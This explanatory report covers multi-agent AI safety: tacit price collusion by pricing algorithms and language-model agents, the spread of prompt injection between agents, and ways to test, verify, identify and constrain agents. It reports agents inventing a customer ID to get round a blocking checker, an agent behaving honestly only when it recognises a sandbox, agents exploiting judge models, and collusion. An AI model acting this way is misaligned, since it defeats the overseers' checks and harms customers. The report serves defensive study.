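The best evidence of tacit collusion outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations that used ordinary pricing algorithms, not language models. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing behaviour, such as faster reactions to competitors. Margins rose only at stations that had competitors and, in markets with two or three stations, only if every station adopted the software. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

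Accounts differ on the size of the effect. Hammond and colleagues give 28% for markets with two stations and 9% for all stations with competitors, but those figures come from the 2020 version of the study. The abstract of the published version gives no percentages. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), written by two of the study's co-authors, summarises the version that the journal had accepted. It puts the average rise at roughly 15%, and at almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all of them adopted. Reid and colleagues' figure of roughly 36% is close to the second figure, while a webinar notice from the Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2024) gives 30%. An estimate of a third or somewhat more is about as precise as these sources allow.

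These figures are for margins, not prices. If a station keeps 8 cents of a litre that sells for 1.40 euros, a 40% higher margin adds about 3 cents to what the driver pays per litre.

After every station in a market had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Algorithms that punish price cuts would produce this pattern, though a fiercely competitive station would also match cuts. Combined with higher margins, the pattern points to collusion. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product.

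### Experiments with language models

Language models can reach high prices in simulated markets without being told to collude. Fish and colleagues showed this in experiments summarised in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), and they found that small changes in prompt wording substantially affected prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found tacit collusion even with an open model of only 7 billion parameters, and random noise in the market, if anything, made the collusion worse. Sellers can also make collusion more reliable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically tuned instructions led to steadier high prices, and the agents carried this behaviour over to new markets.

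Real sellers differ from one another more than the agents in most of these experiments do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such differences affect collusion, mainly with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents instructed to maximise long-run profit set prices 22% above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
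|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |

Differences between sellers therefore tend to break up collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. The rise to 36% with three sellers also shows that adding one competitor isn't always enough.

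Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the set-up around the model also affects prices. They studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer and conventional learning algorithms usually end up pricing near cost. Language-model agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that received only summaries of past results, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. An inspector who looked only at the model and the prompt could miss the effect of these differences in set-up.

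### When collusion pays

A simple model shows why patience matters. Two sellers keep their prices high until one undercuts the other, after which both charge the competitive price forever. Let C be a seller's profit per period while both collude, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and N its profit per period under competition. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a seller values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now.

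A seller that colludes forever earns C/(1 − δ) in present value. One that undercuts earns D once and N from then on, which comes to D + δN/(1 − δ). Collusion holds if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

If a seller earns 18 by undercutting, 10 by colluding and 4 by competing, the threshold is (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) = 8/14, or about 0.57. Sellers that value next period's profit at less than about 57% of today's will undercut.

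Suppose that a regulator imposes an expected penalty of 3 per period on colluders alone. Colluding is then worth 7 per period, and the threshold rises to 11/14, or about 0.79. The threshold rises this far only because the undercutter doesn't pay the penalty. If it also owed the penalty for the period in which it undercut, its profit for that period would be 15, and the threshold would be 8/11, or about 0.73. This is a good argument for leniency towards the first seller to leave a cartel.

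Frequent repricing works in the opposite direction. A seller that undercuts its rival earns extra profit until the rival responds, which takes a year if prices can change only once a year, but a day if they change daily. Shorter periods push the discount factor towards 1, because tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much as today's. For sellers in a fast-changing market who value profit a year from now at half of today's, the last column gives the penalty that would just deter them, on the same scale as the profits of 18, 10 and 4.

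| Prices change | Discount factor per period | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.50 | None |
| Every six months | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| Every month | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Every day | 0.998 | Almost 6 |

With daily price changes, the penalty has to take away nearly the whole gain from collusion (10 − 4 = 6). A rule slowing repricing from every minute to every day would hardly help in this example. A regulator might do better to restrict sellers' access to one another's prices, although customers need those prices too.

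The condition shows when sellers can sustain collusion, but the same sellers could also compete forever, and the model doesn't predict which will happen. The model also assumes that a seller always notices when its rival undercuts it. That was nearly true of German petrol stations, which have to disclose their prices, but it is much less true of companies that negotiate in private.

### Harder cases for the test

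Tacit collusion meets the test for collusion even though the agents never agree on anything. Each agent keeps its price high only because it expects the others to respond to a cut, and customers lose the competition the market is meant to provide. But as Clark and Ershov point out, a company that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break competition law in most countries, because the law targets communication between competitors. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason. A marketplace can use the test to decide when to step in, but meeting the test doesn't establish that anyone has committed an offence.

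Competitors may also use the same pricing provider. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) describes US lawsuits over apartments, hotels and health insurance in which plaintiffs allege that competitors fed private data into one provider's algorithm and accepted the prices it recommended. If the allegations are true, this is collusion by the test, with the provider as the go-between. Two hotels that buy the same software but keep their data separate are harder to judge, because one would have to find out whether their prices are higher than they would be with different software.

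Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* presents the most awkward case for the test. In their model, prices can rise simply because one seller's algorithm reacts faster than its rivals' algorithms. The slower sellers know that it will respond at once to any price cut, so they have less to gain from cutting. No seller punishes another, and Brown and MacKay call the mechanism non-collusive. The test would still flag it, because the sellers gain at their customers' expense by anticipating one another's reactions. Limiting the speed advantage seems fairer here than accusing the fast seller of wrongdoing.

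Clark and Ershov suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets before sellers use them. A tester could cut a simulated rival's price and see whether the agent starts a price war and later returns to the high price. For language-model agents, the tester would need the full set-up, not just the model, given what Bichler and colleagues found.

### Synchronised action

Agents can also destabilise a market even when none of them gains from it. Suppose 100,000 households have agents that switch to the cheapest electricity retailer every night. One retailer cuts its price slightly, and by morning it has far more customers than it can supply. It raises its price, so all the agents leave for the next-cheapest retailer, and the same thing happens there. Each agent did what its owner wanted. If people had done the shopping themselves, many would have been too busy to switch, and the retailers would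 have had time to adjust.

The best-known precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily cut the value of American shares by roughly a trillion dollars. Algorithmic trading contributed to the crash, according to Reid and colleagues, but it may not have been the main cause, and the algorithms weren't language models. Agents could bring this kind of speed to markets where people have so far done the buying.

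The obvious remedy is to slow down switching. If each household's agent checked prices on a random day of the month, about 3,300 would check each day and the retailers could keep up. A marketplace can also require a delay before a switch takes effect, or pause trading with circuit breakers. But delays also protect a retailer that charges too much, because its customers take longer to leave.

### Reputation, deposits, fees and commitments

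A reputation system gives agents a reason to behave well by showing their record to future partners. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, it was the least effective of the mechanisms tested, and it worked slightly worse when agents also saw the records of their partners' past partners. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Better models may use the information more sensibly, but an agent could still wait for a large deal to cheat or start again under a fake identity. Reputation records can also help cartel members identify who undercut the others.

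Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents pay a deposit into escrow before they take on high-stakes tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. If an agent could gain 500 dollars by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in ten, the deposit has to be more than 5,000 dollars to deter cheating. Deposits that large also keep out small firms. If the overseer wrongly punishes 1% of honest deals, each honest deal carries an expected cost of 50 dollars. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the overseer's accuracy, and other agents have an incentive to fool it.

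Fees are better suited to small harms that add up. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents fill with near-duplicates, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The operator could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for one that adds new information. Setting the fee correctly is difficult because an agent that independently confirms a fact may add an entry that looks redundant but is valuable. A tiny tax on every interaction would discourage agents from flooding others with offers, but it would also make checking claims and comparing prices more expensive.

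Binding commitments are the most powerful tool. A smart contract, a program that releases a payment automatically when certain conditions hold, lets two agents rely on each other without trust. Verifying the condition is easy if it is the arrival of a parcel, but much harder if it is the quality of a legal memo. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI judge could decide such cases, but the judge would also need protection from manipulation. Commitments also bind agents to their mistakes, and agents can commit to threats as well as promises. Because contracts can also hold cartels together, a marketplace that offers them should probably refuse any contract between competitors that depends on their prices.

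### The cost of safer agents

All of these tools work by changing what is profitable, and at the moment safety may not be. An agent that checks its sources and waits for a person's approval is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. If customers can't tell the difference, they will choose the cheaper agent, and careful providers will lose business or stop being careful. Tomašev and colleagues call this adverse selection. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects the same pressure to weaken human oversight.

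Tewolde and colleagues simulated competitive pressure by letting successful models become more common over time and unsuccessful ones disappear. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the relatively cooperative GPT-4o died out and the gain from cooperation fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same process raised the gain to 99% or more. This suggests that competition between agents magnifies whatever behaviour the rules reward, and isn't harmful in itself.

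Tomašev and colleagues hope certified agents could charge more. That requires customers to care about the certificate, and certifiers to measure safety well enough that a careless agent can't easily get one. A minimum standard for everyone would remove careful agents' disadvantage more directly. A marketplace can impose one on its own sellers, though some may then move to a marketplace that doesn't.

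### How malicious instructions spread

Some participants want to take control of other people's agents rather than trade with them. They use prompt injection, which works because language models don't reliably distinguish information from instructions they should follow. An agent that reads a hidden instruction in a public post may obey it and copy it into its own messages, which the next company's agent then reads. Each company sees only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to an outside service.

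Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives some idea of how often people try this. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicate posts from a single actor. The count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. A separate investigation found that anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become dangerous after someone had checked it.

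An instruction spreads like an epidemic if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average, and dies out if it compromises fewer. If each passes the instruction to 20 others and 10% of them obey, it compromises two more, and the number of newly compromised agents keeps doubling. If safeguards reduce the share that obey to 4%, each compromises only 0.8 others on average and the instruction dies out. A safeguard can therefore stop the spread even if it is far from perfect, provided that enough organisations use it.

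Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent without any permissions first rephrase outside text. Rephrasing tends to destroy hidden instructions, and if the agent does obey them, it can't do much without permissions. Companies can also filter out invisible text. Within a federation, the operator can label data with its origin so that investigators can trace an infection to its source.

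## Evidence that a system of agents is safe

A safeguard that cuts the share of agents obeying a malicious instruction from 10% to 4% can stop the instruction from spreading, but someone has to show that the share is 4% among the agents in use. To do so, they need to support an assurance claim, which is a statement, backed by evidence, that a particular system has a particular property under particular conditions.

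A marketplace operator might claim that fewer than 1% of purchases exceed the buyer's spending limit. The claim would cover ten agents with specified models, instructions, tools and links, handling ordinary hardware orders with no attackers and no changes to the agents. The operator could support it with 300 simulated purchases in which no agent exceeded a limit. A general claim that "the marketplace is safe" would be nearly useless because it doesn't specify what to test.

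### A system that keeps changing

Testers of ordinary software can usually repeat a test and get the same result, replace the outside world with a fixed stand-in, and finish before release. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents don't fit this pattern. Their behaviour varies from run to run, depends on outside services and people, and can drift as their memories fill up and developers update them. Of the 262 papers it maps on validating such systems, 105 are mainly about behaviour and only 14 are about whether evidence stays valid over time. These counts don't measure the quality of the papers.

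With several agents, it may be unclear what counts as the system. Reid and colleagues point out that the agents and the links between them can change during deployment, and that agents adapt to one another. If a new supplier joins the marketplace, or an existing supplier's vendor replaces the model behind its sales agent, the evidence, strictly speaking, describes a system that no longer exists. But if every change invalidated the safety claim, a busy marketplace would never have a valid one.

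A claim that a system of agents is safe has to specify which changes to the system it covers, and the tests have to include those changes. An operator that expects five to ten agents to be active can test groups of different sizes. It can also decide in advance which changes will require new tests, such as a new model, a new tool or a new kind of link.

The conditions need the same care. "Ordinary hardware orders" might or might not include an order in a foreign currency, or one placed while a supplier's website is down. In practice, the test cases determine which orders the evidence covers, so if no simulated purchase involved a currency conversion, the evidence doesn't cover orders that need one.

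### Testing the whole system in a sandbox

The most direct evidence comes from running all the agents together in a sandbox, a closed environment where their actions have no outside effects. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Connect the agents as they will be connected in use, with imitations of the marketplace and the payment service.
2. Start with a few agents and a few permitted actions, then add more as the results allow.
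3. Let the agents interact for many rounds, because some failures take time to build up.
4. Repeat the test with different orders and different random seeds, since the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.
5. Count the runs in which the property failed.

Suppose the tester sees no failures in 300 runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

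p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the true failure rate were above 1%, 300 runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the conditions the claim covers. Running each of ten orders 30 times also produces 300 runs, but it tests only ten orders. If one order in twenty triggers a failure, a sample of ten orders will include none that do about 60% of the time.

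A breach rate of 1% may also be too high, because a system that makes 10,000 purchases a day would then have about 100 breaches a day. The tester needs about 30,000 runs without a breach to support a claim of less than one breach in 10,000 purchases.

The number of possible groups is a bigger problem. If any of the ten agents can be absent, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty groups, and testing each one 300 times takes 306,900 runs. Even that is too few for a claim about all the groups at once, because if every group failed in exactly 1% of runs, about 50 of them would still show no failures by luck. For 95% confidence that no group has a failure rate above 1%, a tester needs 988 runs without a failure per group, or about a million in total. The links between the agents can also vary. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, which allows 2⁴⁵ patterns of links, or about 35 trillion.

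A tester doesn't have to test all of these and can save runs by choosing a narrower claim, as long as the operator then uses only the groups and links that the claim covers. If the claim covers only the full group of ten with one pattern of links, 300 runs are enough. Testing every pair takes 13,500 runs and could reveal failures that need only two agents.

### Faults injected at handoffs

Some failures occur only after another fault, such as a lost message or an overloaded service. Waiting for these faults in a sandbox would take too long, so testers cause them on purpose, a technique called fault injection. Engineers already use it on conventional software services.

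A tester could, for example, disrupt the handoff between the purchasing agent and the carrier's booking agent by delaying the reply, removing the deadline, delivering the same confirmation twice or making the booking agent unavailable. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool called llmmas-otel and gives the example of a delay between a planning agent and a coding agent. The tool marks the delay in the record of the run so that an engineer can follow its effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) uses matched executions to study communication faults, including those that cause silent failures. If two runs differ only in the fault, comparing them can show what the fault changed, although a model's randomness can also make the runs diverge.

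The tester also needs a definition of a good response to a fault. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) call this "containment" in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*. A system contains a fault if it detects the fault within a set number of steps, responds within a further set number (for instance, by retrying or asking a person) and still produces a final result that meets all the rules. If the purchasing agent notices that the deadline is missing but books the delivery anyway, it has detected the fault without containing it.

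Fault injection can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed to support claims about rare failures. Suppose timeouts affect one purchase in 200, and tests show that the system prevents 90% of them from spoiling the purchase. Timeouts then spoil about one purchase in 2,000. A few hundred runs with injected timeouts can estimate the 90% reasonably well, whereas it would take tens of thousands of ordinary runs to include as many timeouts. But the one-in-2,000 figure also depends on knowing how often timeouts occur in real use, and on the injected timeouts resembling real ones.

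Testers can also use a program to search for damaging faults. Paduraru and colleagues measure the size of each disturbance by how much text it changes, how many faults it triggers and how severe those faults are. The program then searches for the smallest disturbance that makes the system break a rule. This can find combinations that no tester would have thought of. Because the program picks the worst cases, its results show that a failure is possible but not how often to expect it.

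### Traces checked against written rules

A run can end well by luck. For example, the purchasing agent might skip a required check and still place a good order. To catch this, a tester has to look at the steps as well as the result.

In the framework from Paduraru and colleagues, software records every run as a trace. Each entry gives the step number, the agent and its role, the action, the response and the evidence behind any claim. A program then checks the trace against written rules. Some rules apply to one step, for example that an agent may use only the services on its list. Others apply to a sequence of steps, for example that a check must come shortly before any action with outside effects.

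Consider a purchase with a limit of 10,000 dollars:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales agent | Offers the servers for $9,500 |
| 2 | Checking agent | Confirms that $9,500 is within the limit |
| 3 | Sales agent | Adds $900 for delivery |
| 4 | Purchasing agent | Places the order for $10,400 |

If the rule requires a check within the three steps before an order, this trace passes, because the check took place at step 2. A better rule requires the check to cover the same amount as the order. Under that rule, the trace fails at step 4, and the program can report the step and the agent. It can also store the random seed, the services' responses and any injected faults, so engineers can replay the run after they change the system.

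The first broken rule is a good place to start looking, but it isn't always the cause. If the sales agent had promised free delivery before step 1, that promise would be the cause, and the program would miss it unless a rule covered broken promises.

Another rule in the framework detects stuck agents. It adds up the unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and requires the total to fall at least once within a set number of steps. Two agents waiting for each other's approval would break this rule, but agents that keep closing and reopening the same subtask would satisfy it, because the total falls each time they close it.

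Paduraru and colleagues define the method and its measurements but don't report an experiment, so nobody knows yet how many real failures such rules would catch.

Some experimental evidence supports the recommendation to measure broken rules and failed tasks separately. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents based on two small open models handled simulated customer transactions. A checker blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely. When the checker blocked one route, the agents often tried another, for example by inventing a customer's identification number.

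This result comes from a single unreplicated study, and more capable models may cope better with being blocked. A system called Agent-C had more success by replacing forbidden actions with permitted ones. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. In either case, an assurance claim should cover whether the agents finish the job, because a system can achieve high compliance by doing nothing.

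### Contracts between agents

Engineers can specify what each agent must guarantee to the others instead of testing every group of agents. An assume-guarantee contract requires an agent's output to have a stated property whenever its input has a stated property. If one agent's guarantee matches the next agent's assumption, engineers can chain the contracts together.

Suppose a reading agent extracts the total from a supplier's quote and an ordering agent uses that total to place an order. Their contracts are as follows:

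- If the quote is genuine and complete, the reading agent passes on the correct total.
- If the total is correct, the ordering agent stays within the spending limit.

The reading agent keeps its contract in 98% of purchases and the ordering agent in 97%. The first therefore fails in 2% of purchases and the second in 3%. Even if they never fail in the same purchase, at most 5% of purchases involve a failure:

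P(both keep their contracts) ≥ 0.98 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.95

This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. The probability that both agents keep their contracts would be 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506 if the failures were independent, and 0.97 if they overlapped as much as possible. The order stays within the limit when both agents keep their contracts and the quote is genuine, so if 1% of quotes are forged, the guaranteed share of orders within the limit falls from 95% to 94%.

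*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning within a single agent. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policies, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The second checks current conditions and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into its path.

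The researchers argue that one check can't replace all three, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. This is a convincing argument for three checks, but it is less useful for deciding how to build them, since the researchers count a single component that runs the checks in sequence as a hidden version of their design.

They illustrate the calculation with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, which give a probability of at least 0.77 that the outcome is safe. If the later layers do better on plans that have passed the earlier ones, the result could be 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86. They based these numbers loosely on published results for similar components, but didn't test the full design experimentally.

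The guarantee weakens quickly as a chain grows. With 50 agents that each keep their contract 98% of the time, the lower bound on the chain's reliability is zero. To guarantee 95% reliability for the chain, each of the 50 agents would need to be 99.9% reliable, and supporting that figure for one agent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

For a smaller system, contracts can still save a lot of testing. If ten agents together must fail in less than 1% of cases, each agent can fail in at most 0.1%. Showing this for all ten at once, with 95% confidence, takes about 5,300 runs per agent without a failure, or 53,000 in total. Testing every possible group of these agents to the same standard takes about a million runs. The contracts also cover any group in which each agent gets the input it needs.

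The saving holds only if the contracts cover everything that matters for safety. The two agents that can leak customer records together might do so without breaking either contract if neither contract covers the shared folder. The test inputs also have to resemble the messages the agents will send one another, since an agent may handle a tidy test message correctly but fail on a rambling one with the same content.

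Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to extend their approach to several agents. They suggest adding a layer that traces each message back to a verified person, because a message from another agent can mislead without containing an obviously malicious instruction. They also note that standard statistical methods don't directly apply, because the steps in an agent's run depend on one another, and that an update to the underlying model requires new estimates for every layer.

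### Circular contracts

Contracts can fail to prove anything when agents depend on each other in a loop. Suppose a forecasting agent produces a sensible forecast if recent orders reflect real demand, and an ordering agent places orders that reflect real demand if the forecast is sensible. These two contracts alone don't prove that either the forecast or the orders will be sensible, because each assumes what the other guarantees.

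But if the first forecast is ten times too high, the ordering agent buys far too much. The forecasting agent then treats the large orders as a sign of strong demand, so its next forecast is too high as well. Neither agent has broken its contract, because neither received the input that its contract assumes.

One way to avoid the loop is to put the steps in order. If each week's forecast depends only on the previous week's orders, and a person checks the first week's orders, the argument can proceed week by week. But if the agents are not fully reliable, the argument weakens each week. If the two agents together can fail in 5% of weeks, the guaranteed probability that nothing has gone wrong falls to 50% after ten weeks and to zero after twenty. Comparing the forecast with actual sales every week is better, because it breaks the loop and lets the argument restart each time.

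The design from Bensalem and colleagues avoids circularity by running its three checks in a fixed order. If a later check finds a problem, the agent can make a new plan, which must pass all three checks, including any the old plan passed.

### The limits of formal verification

With formal verification, engineers try to prove that a system has a property instead of estimating how often the property holds. They write a mathematical model of the system, and a program called a model checker examines every state the model can reach. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents.

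Combining agents makes a system much harder to check. If each of ten agents can be in 20 states, the system has 20¹⁰ possible states, or about 10 trillion. Dantas and colleagues report that checking standard kinds of properties becomes PSPACE-complete when several agents are combined into one concurrent system. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, and every known method for solving them can take exponential time. For a single agent, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

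It can be harder still to determine what a group of agents could force to happen, such as whether three sellers could keep prices high whatever the buyers do. If every agent sees the full state of the system, a model checker can answer simple questions of this kind in polynomial time. If agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. Dantas and colleagues consider the second case the realistic one, since agents don't normally see one another's reasoning.

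These results are about the worst case, so engineers may still be able to prove a property of a small system, such as two agents that exchange five kinds of messages. The undecidability also depends on the agents having unlimited memory. If their memory has a fixed limit, a program could in principle try every possible strategy, although there would usually be far too many to check. The two multi-agent studies in the review avoid the difficulty by modelling the agents as a single process, so they don't show how to verify agents that act at the same time.

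Verification works best on fixed workflows. The tool AgentProof checked 18 of them and found structural defects in 27%, while 55% failed a rule about human approval. It can check a workflow with up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. But the steps must be specified in advance, and most agents choose theirs as they go. Verified systems in which agents do this have handled plans of only about 5 to 30 actions.

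A proof is also only as reliable as the formal description it is based on. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language with correct grammar 96.1% of the time, but with the correct meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so these rates are probably out of date, but a model checker could still approve a system because someone gave it the wrong rule. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest certainty rating, mostly because each rests on one or two narrow studies.

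### Joint testing between organisations

When several organisations own the agents, no single organisation can test the whole system in a sandbox. Reid and colleagues suggest that a federation require its members to test their agents together in a shared environment. In the hardware marketplace, each supplier would enter its sales agent, the buyer would enter its purchasing agent, and the operator would run simulated orders and inject faults. Agents with different goals would then interact before any money was at stake, whereas a company that simulates its rivals has to guess how they bargain.

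Members may be reluctant to enter their real agents, however, because a supplier that does so could reveal its bargaining strategy to competitors. The operator could keep the agents' instructions and messages secret and publish only whether the property held, but then the members would learn less about why a run failed. A supplier could also enter a milder agent than the one it uses, so the operator needs a way to check for this.

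If the counterparties are unknown, a company has to build substitutes to test its agent against. Reid and colleagues mention using copies of the company's own agent. Copies take little work to set up, but they share the original's habits and may be unusually easy for it to deal with. The company should also test against careless and hostile counterparties, and its safety claim should list the kinds it tested.

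Tests can prove that an agent has an ability, but not that it lacks one, because the agent may have a reason to hide it. Suppose a sales agent recognises the sandbox by its made-up company names and bargains honestly only there. Three hundred clean runs would then reveal nothing about how it treats real customers, because any estimate based on them assumes that the agent behaves the same way in both places. Since a company can't rule out hidden abilities in someone else's agent, Reid and colleagues recommend that it test whether its own agent can withstand a capable and hostile one.

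Test results also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same slots with new strategies and faster responses. The agent's own success may have attracted some of them, in which case using the agent changed the conditions under which it had passed. A company can repeat a fixed set of tasks to check whether its agent has changed, and update the simulated marketplace to check whether the agent can still cope. Monitoring in operation can show when a new test is due.

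### AI judges

A short program can check whether an order exceeds a spending limit, but it can't decide whether a sales agent misled a buyer. Testers often use another language model to judge questions like this, because people can't read thousands of conversations.

A judge's mistakes weaken the statistics. If it detects only half of all failures, 300 runs without a reported failure show that the true rate is below about 2%, not 1%. If it never detects some type of failure, no number of runs can put an upper bound on how often that type occurs.

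A judge model may miss the agents' errors when it shares their blind spots, as models often do. Reid and colleagues warn that a judge may also be too agreeable towards the system it evaluates. If developers train the agents on the judge's scores, the agents can learn to exploit its weaknesses, and the scores will rise faster than the quality of the work.

Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges reviewed plans for household robots and, at best, found 90% of the errors with no false alarms. At that detection rate, the bound from 300 clean runs would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%. But Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias, and errors in a household plan may be easier to notice than deception in a negotiation.

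Testers can measure a judge's accuracy by giving it runs with known failures, including some created through fault injection. This may overestimate the judge's accuracy, since planted failures tend to be more obvious than natural ones, so it helps to have people review a random sample of the runs the judge passed. Ordinary code should make every check it can, leaving fewer to the judge.

### Narrower claims about open environments

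All these difficulties occur together on the open web. Nobody can list the agents, require them to take part in tests or stop them from changing, and some of them belong to attackers. It is impossible to provide assurance that a whole open ecosystem is safe, because the system and the conditions have no definite limits and no set of tests could represent them.

A company can still support some claims about its own agent without predicting how other parties' agents will behave. Suppose the payment software, not the language model, rejects any order above $10,000. The agent then can't spend more than that on one order, no matter what a counterparty writes to it. To support this claim, the company can review and test a fairly short program and have hostile testers look for another way to pay.

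The claim is useful but easy to overestimate. An attacker could still persuade the agent to place ten bad orders of 9,000 dollars each, so the company also needs a limit on total spending. Neither limit ensures that the agent buys the right servers.

Claims of this kind also suit the people who approve agents. Reid and colleagues observe that many agents never get past the experimental stage, because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions they can't list. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until assessors can list them. For agents that need more freedom, the researchers suggest having a person approve each plan, or extending the agent's permissions gradually as evidence of good behaviour accumulates. The second approach depends on good behaviour on small tasks predicting good behaviour on large ones, which it may not do if the agent can tell the difference.

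Evidence that each agent is safe on its own doesn't show that the population is safe. Each of 100,000 household agents could stay within its spending limit while together they overwhelmed an electricity retailer. Whoever controls the shared environment can limit this risk. For example, a service that processes switches between retailers could accept at most 5,000 a day and show that this cap holds whatever the agents do. Nobody has that kind of control over much of the open web. A company whose agent operates there can show how much the agent could lose in a crash, but not how likely a crash is.

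## Identifying, overseeing and stopping agents in operation

Tests can't cover everything agents will meet in use, so somebody has to watch them while they work and step in when something goes wrong. Suppose the operator of the hardware marketplace notices a purchasing agent placing strange orders. To respond sensibly, the operator must first find out which running agent this is, whom to contact about it, what it is allowed to do and what it has done.

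### Which agent, and for whom

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four things that an agent's identity can refer to: the model, the configured agent (with its instructions and tools), the running copy, and the authority given to that copy by a person or organisation. If a company runs 40 copies of one purchasing agent and one overspends, the operator wants to suspend that copy and leave the other 39 running, but the model's name doesn't identify which copy it is. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a separate identity for each running copy, linked to a named owner.

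Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents share a key and one places an order, the log doesn't show which one did, and cancelling the key stops all five. Some agents use an employee's login, so the log records the order under the name of someone who may never have seen it.

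Better technology for identifying agents already exists. An identity service can inspect an agent before giving it a credential, for example by checking which software image it runs from and which account it runs under. The agent then signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copies the request can't reuse it. The payments company Block runs a system of this kind in production.

A valid credential proves only that a request came from a program with the right key. The agent can still read a malicious instruction afterwards and obey it. Some proposals add a digital fingerprint of the model to the credential, so that any change to the model makes the credential invalid. A counterparty could then confirm that it is dealing with the tested model, but it still couldn't predict what the model would do with a new message.

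### Permissions that shrink

An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the authority the task requires. Suppose a purchasing agent can spend 10,000 dollars and asks a second agent to arrange delivery. The second agent needs permission to spend perhaps 900 dollars on freight, once, this week. If it inherits the full budget, anyone who takes control of it can spend all 10,000 dollars.

Existing login standards can record who delegated to whom, but as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, this record doesn't reduce what the last agent can do. One solution is a token that lets any holder add restrictions but lets nobody remove them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses such tokens and automatically selects the permissions an agent needs. The cryptography guarantees that the delivery agent has no more authority than the purchasing agent, but it doesn't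 guarantee that 900 dollars was the right amount, since a language model may have chosen it.

Narrow permissions also fail if an agent can use another agent's permissions. An agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds might ask the finance agent to issue one, and the finance agent might comply because the request came from inside the company. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the finance agent's software has to check the authority behind the request as well as its own.

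Some actions are dangerous only when they follow certain others. *Bounded Agents* argues that permissions should depend on what an agent has already done. For example, an agent that has read customer records could lose the ability to email outsiders for the rest of the session. But if it had saved the records to a shared folder, a second agent could still email them out, unless the restriction also applied to any agent that read the copy.

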